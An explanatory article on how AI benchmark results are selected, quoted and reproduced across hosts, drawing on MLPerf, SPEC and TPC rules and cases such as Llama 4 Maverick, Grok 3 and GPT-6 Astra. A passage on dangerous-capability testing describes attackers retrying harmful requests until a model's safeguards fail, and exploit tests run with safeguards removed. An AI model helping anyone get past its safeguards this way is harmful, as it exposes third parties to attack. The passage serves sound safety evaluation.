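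Google Cloud directs customers to a card for each partner model in its catalogue, Model Garden. A buyer who finds a score on one of these cards should ask who ran the test. Customers can also test partner models such as Claude and Llama themselves with Google Cloud's evaluation service, and Microsoft lets Foundry customers run built-in benchmarks on their own deployments. An integrator choosing between two models could therefore test both under the same set-up without building the test software.

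### Rules for quoting a result

Computer makers had this problem long before AI developers did. insideHPC's *TPC-DS 2.0* (2015) describes how vendors of big-data systems ran selected parts of a database benchmark in their own way and advertised the results, though none completed the full test. The article calls this "benchmarketing" and explains that the same practice led Omri Serlin to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) 25 years earlier. The TPC and two similar bodies now have detailed rules on how companies may quote results.

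**MLPerf.** MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run machine-learning models. The industry consortium MLCommons owns the name. A company that wants to quote a result under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* has to go through several steps:

1. It checks whether MLCommons has reviewed the result. If not, it writes "unverified" next to each score and states that MLCommons has not verified it.
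2. It names the organisation that submitted the result, the benchmark and its version, and the system tested.
3. It adds a legible footnote with further details, including the date and source of retrieval and the result's identification number. If the result appears in an image with accompanying text, the footnote must be text and not part of the image.
4. It compares the result only with MLPerf results from the same benchmark and scenario, and from versions that MLCommons lists as compatible.
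5. It states any difference between the two results in version, division, category, scenario, verification or number of chips.

In one of MLCommons' examples, a fictional company that beats a competitor must disclose that it used 8 chips and the competitor used 16. The rule on footnotes would also have helped customers who saw Anthropic's Frontier-Bench chart without the note saying that another model had sometimes taken over.

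The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks for processors and other computer systems. Under the fair use rules that SPEC updated in May 2026, a company must name a public source for each result, give the date it retrieved the data and state the basis for the comparison. It may not compare results from different SPEC benchmarks, or from different major releases of the same one, except as an approximate historical trend. Numbers that do not meet the test rules need a clear label, such as "(nc)" for non-compliant. New results on a retired benchmark must carry a notice of its retirement. A similar rule for AI would have required a warning beside new SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark.

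A company does not have to update an old claim when someone publishes a better result, because the date shows when the claim was true. The same rule seems sensible for AI catalogues. It does not cover errors, because those claims were not true on that date either.

The TPC's benchmarks measure database systems. TPC policies require each claim to be truthful and to carry an "as of" date and a link to the result. A knowledgeable non-expert must be able to check the claim from public information. A company that runs only part of a TPC benchmark, or changes it, must follow the shorter guide from TPC (2019), which requires it to put "Derived from" before the benchmark's name, list its changes and state that the result is not comparable with official ones. Under such a rule, a score on 477 of 500 tasks would carry a visible label.

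Under another TPC rule, a company that sells an already tested system under a different name may reuse the result only if no performance or functional characteristic has changed. The host in the invented example serves M on cheaper settings than the developer tested, so it could not reuse the 82% under this rule.

All three bodies can penalise violations. MLCommons requires violators to take down the content within three business days of notice, and can also issue a public statement or bar them from submitting results. The TPC can fine members up to $10,000, publicise the violation and start proceedings to expel them. These fines are small for a large technology company, so the publicity probably matters more. SPEC also invalidates results that broke the rules for running a test. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC rejected those results because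 Intel's compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, had used unfair optimisations.

These powers rest on trademarks, membership and control over which results count as official, all of which a typical AI benchmark lacks. A developer can usually download the dataset from a public repository without agreeing to any rules on advertising. But a benchmark's owner can set such rules for AI, as MLCommons has shown with its safety benchmark AILuminate. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. That prevents misleading scores, but it also prevents a deployer from publishing an honest test of its own, so labelling unverified results, as MLPerf does, seems better for most AI benchmarks.

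Even when enforced, rules on quoting scores reveal differences in test conditions without removing them, and they do not stop a company from choosing an odd basis for comparison. SPEC's guidance gives the example of a company that claims the best performance among systems available with Art Deco paint. SPEC accepts that a rival might call this claim silly, but the claim would not break the rules for that reason alone.

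A seller can adopt the useful parts voluntarily. The integrator's brochure might then read: "The model's developer reported on 1 December 2026 that the underlying model solved 82% of 500 programming tasks at its highest reasoning effort, with tools. No outside body has verified this result." An insurer would be much less likely to read that as a claim about insurance.

### Whether a common set-up is fair

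Developers can object that no common set-up is neutral. A model trained to use one set of tools and commands may look weaker in a scaffold with different ones than it would to its customers. Another model might score higher only because it suits the tester's software. The swings of 11% and 15% between scaffolds, and MiniMax's 23 points, lend this objection some support.

Epoch AI replies that when testers adapt the scaffold to each model, they can keep adjusting it until the score rises, and the result then partly measures how hard they tried. It recommends a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and leading products, such as Claude Code, for finding out what the strongest systems can do.

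That is a good division of labour, but the right choice also depends on what the buyer will use. A company that plans to give its engineers Claude Code should look at results obtained with Claude Code. An integrator that writes its own scaffold won't benefit from the developer's scaffold, so results from the common set-up are probably a better guide for choosing a shortlist. It should then test the shortlisted models in its own scaffold, on its own kind of task.

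Catalogues can serve both kinds of buyer by publishing two scores. SPEC does something similar for processors. Its CPU benchmarks have a "base" score, which requires largely uniform compiler settings, and a "peak" score, for which the tester may tune the settings for each program. A company that quotes a measured result from SPEC's CPU 2026 benchmark must include the base score.

Suppose M scored 78% in a common scaffold and 82% in its developer's own, while the rival scored 77% in the common scaffold and 79% in its own developer's. A buyer could see that M's lead shrinks from three points to one when both models use the same software, and that M gains more from its developer's scaffold than the rival does from its own. The tester would have to run every model twice. An outside organisation should probably choose the common scaffold, because the other developers would have reason to complain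 if one developer, or a host that sells its own models, chose it.

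## Selection: which runs, settings and model versions get reported

Developers run many more tests than they publish. Selection means choosing, before or after testing, which results readers will see. If M's developer had tested M twenty times and published only the best run, 82% would still be an accurate record of that run, but a buyer who saw only that score would usually take it as typical and expect too much of M.

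A developer can select among versions of its model, among attempts at each task, among settings, and among benchmarks.

### The best of several versions

Near the end of training, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model. Suppose M's developer has ten, all equally good, and each would average 80% on a 500-task benchmark. Chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is the standard error of a score of 80% on 500 tasks. The developer doesn't know that the versions are equal, so it publishes the highest score. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the middle:

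1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 2.8 points.

The published score would average 82.8% for a model whose true level is 80%. That is nearly the whole of M's lead over its rival, and the usual margin of error does not cover it. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 point |
| 5 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 3.4 points |
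| 50 | 4.0 points |

These gains are close to the most that luck alone can add on such a benchmark, since versions that are consistent on each task differ by less than 1.8 points.

Model versions are rarely equally good, so the one with the highest score is usually both better and luckier than the rest. If the versions' true levels and the chance variation in their scores each had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best of ten would score about 3.9 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would be real. The developer can remove the luck by running the chosen version again on new tasks and publishing the second score.

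Developers do not always release the version that scored best. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduces, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That version took second place, but the one that developers could download was different.

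The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell to fifth under LMArena's "style control", which separates the content of answers from their presentation, so some of its appeal probably came from formatting. Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta's spokesperson called it "a chat optimized version we experimented with", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. LMArena then decided to score only the unmodified model. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post of 11 April showing the unmodified model in 32nd place.

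Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained the model on test questions, which a Meta executive denied at the time (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had little reason to protect Meta, but his account fits what LMArena had already found. It does not contradict the executive's denial, because LeCun described selecting models by benchmark, which is different from training on the test questions (contamination).

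Meta's next published results looked less selective. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, Fortune (2026) described them as competitive but not dominant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* has appendices on evaluation settings, scaffolds and confidence intervals.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Maverick was an extreme case of a common practice. LMArena let developers test unreleased versions anonymously and publish only the ones they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025 (43 including the separate leaderboard for images) and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

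They also measured the advantage of submitting several versions and reporting the best. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above a single submission.

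LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It says the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers chose to let the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It adds that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, that any developer may test privately, and that it has published its policy since March 2024.

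LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within chance, since each score had a margin of about 20 points. But Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies to show that chance alone can produce such a gap, and a developer that can withdraw scores can keep the lucky one. The margins imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 20 identical copies would gain about 20 points from luck. The simulation's gain of 50 points therefore requires versions that voters like to different degrees. LMArena regards finding the better version as a benefit of the leaderboard. Buyers do benefit if the developer releases that version, but if it releases another, as Meta did, the whole gain is misleading.

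LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. The policy of 30 April 2026 in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer that lists a model before public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. Scores from private testing stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw an anonymous one partway through. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Without either measure, readers still can't tell how many versions a developer tested before one appeared on the leaderboard.

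### Several attempts at each task

Suppose a model solves a task half the time. The chance that it fails four independent attempts is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, or 94%.

A developer could truthfully report a 50% success rate for a model if it counts single attempts, or 94% if it counts a task as solved when any of four attempts is right. The higher figure helps a buyer only if the buyer can tell which attempt was right. A programmer can often do so by running a good set of software tests, but an insurer with four conflicting recommendations on one claim has no way to tell.

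The arithmetic also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real tasks differ in difficulty. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Most of its failures were evidently on tasks that it would keep failing. A buyer therefore cannot calculate a one-attempt score from a four-attempt score, or the reverse. OpenAI gave both and put the one-attempt figures in its main table.

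Another method takes many attempts and reports the most common answer. This needs no grader to find the right attempt, so a customer could do the same, at many times the cost of a single attempt. Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be reported, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%, the right answer wins a vote among 64 attempts about 93% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the right answer wins about 4% of the time.

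xAI used a vote of 64 to launch Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, with "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Few readers would know that the term in brackets meant 64 attempts. Data Phoenix gives the scores side by side:

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
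| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing its voted scores with the 86.6% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored at high effort. Both Grok models beat that figure with a vote but fall short of it on one attempt. The smaller Grok does better than the larger one on one attempt but worse with a vote. According to Tech Edition, xAI co-founder Igor Babushkin replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, though those mostly compared OpenAI's own models with each other. An outside researcher then made a fuller chart showing nearly every model's result with a vote over 64 attempts.

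### Costly and unusual settings

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, as The Decoder reported. Epoch first disclosed that day that OpenAI had helped fund the benchmark, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%.

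BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. The higher one made the news. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems, since OpenAI's set had 180 and Epoch's had 290. The problems alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Even if Epoch's set contained all 180 and o3 had failed every added one, a score of 25% on the smaller set would be about 15% on the larger, still above the 10% that Epoch found. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI also said it had tuned the released o3 for speed. The December score therefore came from a different version of o3 and probably a different set-up.

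The same thing had happened with the smaller o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of over 32%, which it got with a programming tool, to Epoch's 11%, and quotes Epoch saying it lacked "full insight into their methods".

Developers sometimes sell the setting that uses more compute as a separate product, which makes the choice of setting easier to see. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports 25.4% for Grok 4 alone on that test, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents at once. A reseller of plain Grok 4 who advertised 44.4% would be quoting a different product's score.

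The launch of GPT-6 Astra combined several of these choices. A line under OpenAI's results states that the scores "are the maximum at any effort". One of them is 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra at six effort levels in two scaffolds. Its standard scaffold is the same for every developer's model, while the provider's scaffold uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve scores:

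| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reporting the best of six effort levels added less than two points to the average in the provider's scaffold. The choice of scaffold added 37 points to Astra's best score.

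OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was run on the standard scaffold. A footnote disclosed Astra's scaffold, but the comparison spread without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage left out the caveat, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that Sol did about three times better on the benchmark's public games with the same memory features, so it knew that the 7.8% understated what Sol could do.

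Some of the launch figures changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI told her that the higher figure reflected a reasoning level it did not sell. OpenAI's table now gives 5.5%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told her that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a figure. A reseller who copied the post on the first afternoon would have needed that explanation to decide which figure to keep.

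### The benchmarks that flatter

A developer that tests its model, M, fairly on every benchmark can still choose which results to put first. Suppose M and a rival were equally good, so that each benchmark was a coin toss between them. M would lead on at least three of ten benchmarks about 95% of the time, so its developer could almost always open its report with three wins.

The first paragraph of OpenAI's post on Astra reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Later tables include tests where Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1, such as Humanity's Last Exam with tools (57.2% against 65.0%) and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (61.2 against 65.7). The full post gives a fair picture, but a reseller who copies only the opening leaves out the results where Astra trails.

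Developers can also be selective about which rival models they compare theirs with. Fortune noted that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it did not say how the model compared with the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

xAI did better in August 2026 than it had with Grok 3. According to the blog post Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, its launch page for Grok 4.6 compared four models on ten benchmarks and marked the best score on each in bold, and seven of the ten bold scores belonged to competitors.

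### Should buyers get ordinary-use scores?

These cases suggest a rule that developers should give buyers scores obtained under ordinary-use conditions. That means a version the buyer can get, at its default settings, with one attempt per task. The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. Buyers use scores mainly to forecast how a product will do in their own work.
2. A forecast is better when the test conditions are closer to the conditions of use.
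3. The conditions behind peak scores are often not the ones that buyers will have.
4. Buyers cannot work out the ordinary score from the peak score, but developers can measure it.

Buyers want evaluation results to predict how a model will perform in their own use, though researchers and regulators read the same tables for other reasons. These predictions are better when the test conditions are closer to the buyer's, but a test can copy the buyer's settings exactly and still contain nothing like the buyer's tasks.

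The premise about peak conditions holds for Grok 3's vote of 64 and Maverick's experimental version, but it weakens or fails for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves once the record grew long. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, keep the reasoning and summarise older material. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. For customers who use those features, the higher score reflects ordinary conditions. Astra's best run cost $18,817 in the provider's scaffold and $26,098 in the standard one. Because ordinary conditions sometimes produce the higher score, a developer cannot satisfy the rule simply by publishing its lowest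 number.

Ordinary use also differs between customers. An integrator that uses the older Chat Completions format may not get the memory features, while one that pays for maximum effort on every request ordinarily runs the model close to its peak. The developer would have to choose a reference point, and default settings seem best because they apply to customers who change nothing.

The strongest premise is that buyers can't convert a score from one setting to another. Moving from a vote over 64 attempts to a single attempt lowered Grok 3's score by 16 points and Grok 3 mini's by about 9, so no standard adjustment exists. It is less clear that developers can always afford the extra measurements. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $359,000 in total. One more run at default settings would usually cost far less, especially on a set of short questions, but a small developer might reasonably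 limit the extra runs to a few benchmarks.

### The case for peak scores

A developer can reply that its best score is accurate and useful. A buyer with a hard problem may be willing to pay for 64 attempts or the highest effort setting, and needs to know what performance to expect from them. A research group choosing a model for a difficult proof cares more about the model's best performance than its average. The best score also shows what a customer might get from a model it already has by using a better scaffold.

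The reply is strongest for dangerous capabilities. A developer testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs to know the most a determined person could get from it, because an underestimate could lead the developer to release the model with too little protection. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without its production safeguards and got the 100% it reports. The launched product refuses to create working exploits, so an ordinary-use test would probably have given a score near zero, which would not have shown what would happen if the safeguards failed.

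Attackers can also retry, and they can tell which attempt succeeded because the exploit works. M's developer reports that 6% of harmful requests succeed against the model alone. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, chance of succeeding at least once. The best of many attempts is therefore the realistic case for assessing the danger.

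This is a good argument against publishing only ordinary-use scores, but it doesn't justify withholding them. It also doesn't justify publishing a peak score without labelling it, since a research group that wants to buy the best performance needs to know which settings produce it and what they cost. OpenAI seems to accept the principle for its launch post. Its spokesperson told Forlini that the figures should be its "best estimate of available model performance", which is hard to reconcile with reporting the maximum at any effort level unless the reader can see which level produced it.

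After the Astra tests, ARC Prize decided to publish results from both scaffolds, clearly labeled, because they measure different things. Developers could do the same with peak and ordinary-use scores, putting the ordinary-use score first in material for buyers and the peak score first in reports on dangerous capabilities.

The peak label would have to give the effort level, the scaffold, the number of attempts and how the tester combined them, the cost per task, and whether customers can buy that configuration. It would also state how many versions the developer tried and whether the score comes from a fresh run of the chosen one. M's 82% would be labeled "peak: highest effort, with tools, one attempt per task, best of ten versions, not re-run", if that was how the developer got it. M's score at default settings would appear beside it, and the integrator could put that score in its brochure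 with much less risk of promising more than the model usually delivers.

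## Whether a score holds for the model a reseller delivers

Even a score obtained at default settings comes from one copy of the model, usually the one the developer ran. Anyone who repeats the score to a customer assumes that the endpoint sold behaves like the model tested. If it doesn't, an accurate, fairly chosen score can still be wrong for the product the customer receives.

The assumption is easy to miss because the developer and the host use the same name for the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that the name is too coarse to identify what a customer buys. They studied open-weight models, which anyone may download and serve, at 29 hosts in the last quarter of 2025. They describe the purchase as a "service object" with eight parts: the model variant, the host, the request format, the context limit, the price, the speed, the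 reliability and the time of measurement. Most listed prices for popular models stayed close to the developer's own, while speed, context limits and error handling varied much more. The researchers did not test the quality of answers, which other work has measured, and several of them work for the routing service that supplied the data.

### What a host can change

**Numerical precision.** A host can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights as numbers with fewer digits, which is called quantization. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version needs fewer chips. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so the host has to round the weights, which slightly shifts the probability of each next word. This usually doesn't change a short answer, but in a long chain of reasoning one different word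 near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

Developers sometimes release models in low precision. Much of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b uses a 4-bit format as released. Low precision matters when the host goes below what the developer recommends.

If a customer's request doesn't specify a temperature or reasoning effort, the host's default applies. A host's software can also ignore a setting the customer specified. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports an August 2025 test in which Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort on eleven hosts. Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination 32 times on each host and compared the median scores. Each of the exam's 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

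| Host | Median score |
|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% |
| Amazon | 83.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% |

A Microsoft employee attributed Azure's result to an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, which ran every request at medium effort even when customers asked for high. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure's median had risen to 93.3%. CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open models, had claimed in a press release that they "retain original accuracy".

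**Context and output limits.** A host may cap how much text the model can read or write in one request. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a low output cap can cut it off before the answer, and the grader then marks the task as failed. Li and colleagues note that context limits work like a threshold. An endpoint that accepts 100,000 tokens is no worse than one that accepts 200,000 until a customer sends a 150,000-token file.

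**Tool calls.** To use a tool, a model writes a request in a set format, and the host's software has to recognise it and pass it on. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of how badly this can fail. The engineer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own endpoint had made 1,286 successful tool calls on that test, and the engineer's copy made 218. There were three causes:

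1. vLLM dropped an instruction it did not recognise, so the prompt lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. The model often carried on with plain text.
2. When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a small piece of code, which then appeared in the prompt.
3. vLLM accepted only one way of labelling a tool call and threw away valid calls whose labels differed slightly.

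After Moonshot and the engineer fixed the prompts, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. Roughly 300 still failed, some because the model called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's endpoint prevents this with a component that vLLM lacked. Kimi K2's reputation for using tools well therefore depends partly on software that a host doesn't get when it downloads the weights.

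Hosts keep changing their serving software after launch, often to make it faster, and customers may not hear about it. A dishonest seller can serve a different model under the advertised name.

### Scoring hosts against a reference

Artificial Analysis turned its 2025 comparison into a regular measurement in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each host's endpoint with a reference deployment, a copy of the official weights that Artificial Analysis runs itself as the developer recommends. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes three tests:

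| Test | Tasks | Runs | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 500 | 3 | Faulty parsing, limits on tools |
| Hard academic questions | 250 | 10 | Low output limits, low effort, reduced precision |
| Questions on long documents | 25 | 10 | Small context limits, cut inputs, empty responses |

The index is the average of three ratios, each the endpoint's score on one test divided by the reference's score. A score of 100% means that the endpoint matches the reference. Each score has a 95% interval that allows for chance variation in both the endpoint's runs and the reference's. If the interval includes 100%, Artificial Analysis treats the endpoint as matching. About one faithful endpoint in twenty will still have an interval that excludes 100% by chance, so a table of fifteen hosts could include one.

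Averaging the three tests can hide a serious fault in one of them. On gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling against 37% for the reference, a ratio of 59%. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be (59 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 86%. An integrator building an agent would see a loss of only 14%, even though the tool-calling score had fallen by about two-fifths.

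The first results also showed that tight output limits can greatly lower scores. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z AI, the endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b returned roughly half as many tokens as the reference. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints matched the reference score, and the developer's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

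Two versions of the table for gpt-oss-120b allow a comparison over time. The August scores come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, and the November scores and costs from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*:

| Host | August 2026 | November 2026 | Cost per task, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% | $0.35 |
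| CoreWeave | 98% | 100% | $0.07 |
| DeepInfra | 97% | 98% | $0.09 |
| Microsoft Azure | 93% | 97% | $0.35 |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% | $0.76 |
| Groq | 86% | 90% | $0.32 |
| Together AI | not listed | 81% | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% | $0.21 |

Price is a poor guide, since the cheapest host matched the reference and Together AI charged as much per task as Amazon for a much lower score. A host's name isn't enough either, because one host can offer more than one endpoint for the same model. In August, DeepInfra's "Turbo" endpoint was four times as fast as its ordinary one and scored 84%.

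Eleven of the 12 hosts with scores in both tables scored higher in November than in August. That many hosts are unlikely to have improved their service at once. Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index on 9 November, which probably explains part of the rise. A reseller who quotes an endpoint score needs to give the index version as well as the date.

The index measures the best an endpoint can do. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature and uses the highest effort and largest output limit that each endpoint supports. An endpoint with a poor default setting could still score 100%, but an integrator who kept that setting would get worse results than the index measured.

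### A developer's own check on its hosts

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to check hosts themselves, since users blame the model when the host is at fault, as Chaudhary points out in a blog post. Moonshot published a tool for checking how hosts handle Kimi K2's tool calls, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) gives the reason that performance is "inconsistent across API vendors". EvalScope, a program for running model tests, has a version of this check that replays 2,000 of Moonshot's prompts and compares the tested endpoint's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's endpoint.

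The score is an F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the endpoint's tool calls that came on prompts where Moonshot's endpoint also made one. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the endpoint matched. The engineer's repaired copy of Kimi K2 had a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%, so its F1 was

2 × 0.82 × 0.85 / (0.82 + 0.85) ≈ 0.84.

This measures similarity to Moonshot's endpoint. An endpoint loses marks for any difference, even a sensible one.

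The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier covers more faults. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks: the handling of settings, text in images, other images, a long mathematics exam, tool calls, and a programming benchmark that Moonshot has not released. The mathematics exam is included because long answers expose quantization faults that short tests miss. Moonshot also publishes its own endpoint's scores on three of the checks, with the settings used, to give hosts a target.

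The settings check comes first because Moonshot had traced many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. Kimi's reasoning mode is meant to run at a temperature of 1.0. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the check sends requests with other values, which the host should reject because a host that accepts them may return worse answers without warning.

Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it checks. The open scripts reduce that concern, because a host can run most of the checks itself and dispute the result. The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which a host can manage more easily than a small integrator can. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and it plans a public leaderboard. Chaudhary reports that some hosts once scored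 as low as about 50% for similarity to Moonshot's endpoint. Chaudhary also reports that results have since improved, and suspects that such efforts are part of the reason.

### Comparing the answers themselves

Benchmarks need questions with checkable answers, and the buyer's work may have none. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs no grading. It asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model under the same settings:

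1. The tester chooses prompts. In the main experiments these were the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which the two texts agree. This is the pair's similarity.
4. The tester averages the similarities within the reference's answers, within the endpoint's answers, and between the two sets, and calculates

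   D = within reference + within endpoint − 2 × between.

5. The tester mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and calculates D for each split. If the real D is larger than nearly all of the random ones, the endpoint differs from the reference.

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar across the sets as within them, and D should be close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 within the reference set, 0.34 within the endpoint set and 0.28 between them. Then D is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. The random splits show whether 0.08 is larger than chance would produce.

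In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. In a harder version, where the tester sees only characters, as an outside customer would, it caught a 4-bit copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B every time but flagged an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time. By chance, it would flag an unaltered model 5% of the time. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that the host left the model unaltered, though an alteration this hard to detect may do little harm.

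Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. To be fair to hosts, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the usual 16-bit version. Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every test, Perplexity failed every one and Amazon failed several. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed any technique that alters answers. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and states that no host saw the results before publication.

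An endpoint that fails is different, but not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, larger differences were only moderately correlated with larger gaps in accuracy. A host's old result also shouldn't be applied to its next model. Amazon's Llama endpoints did badly in 2024, but its gpt-oss-120b endpoint has the highest score in the 2026 tables.

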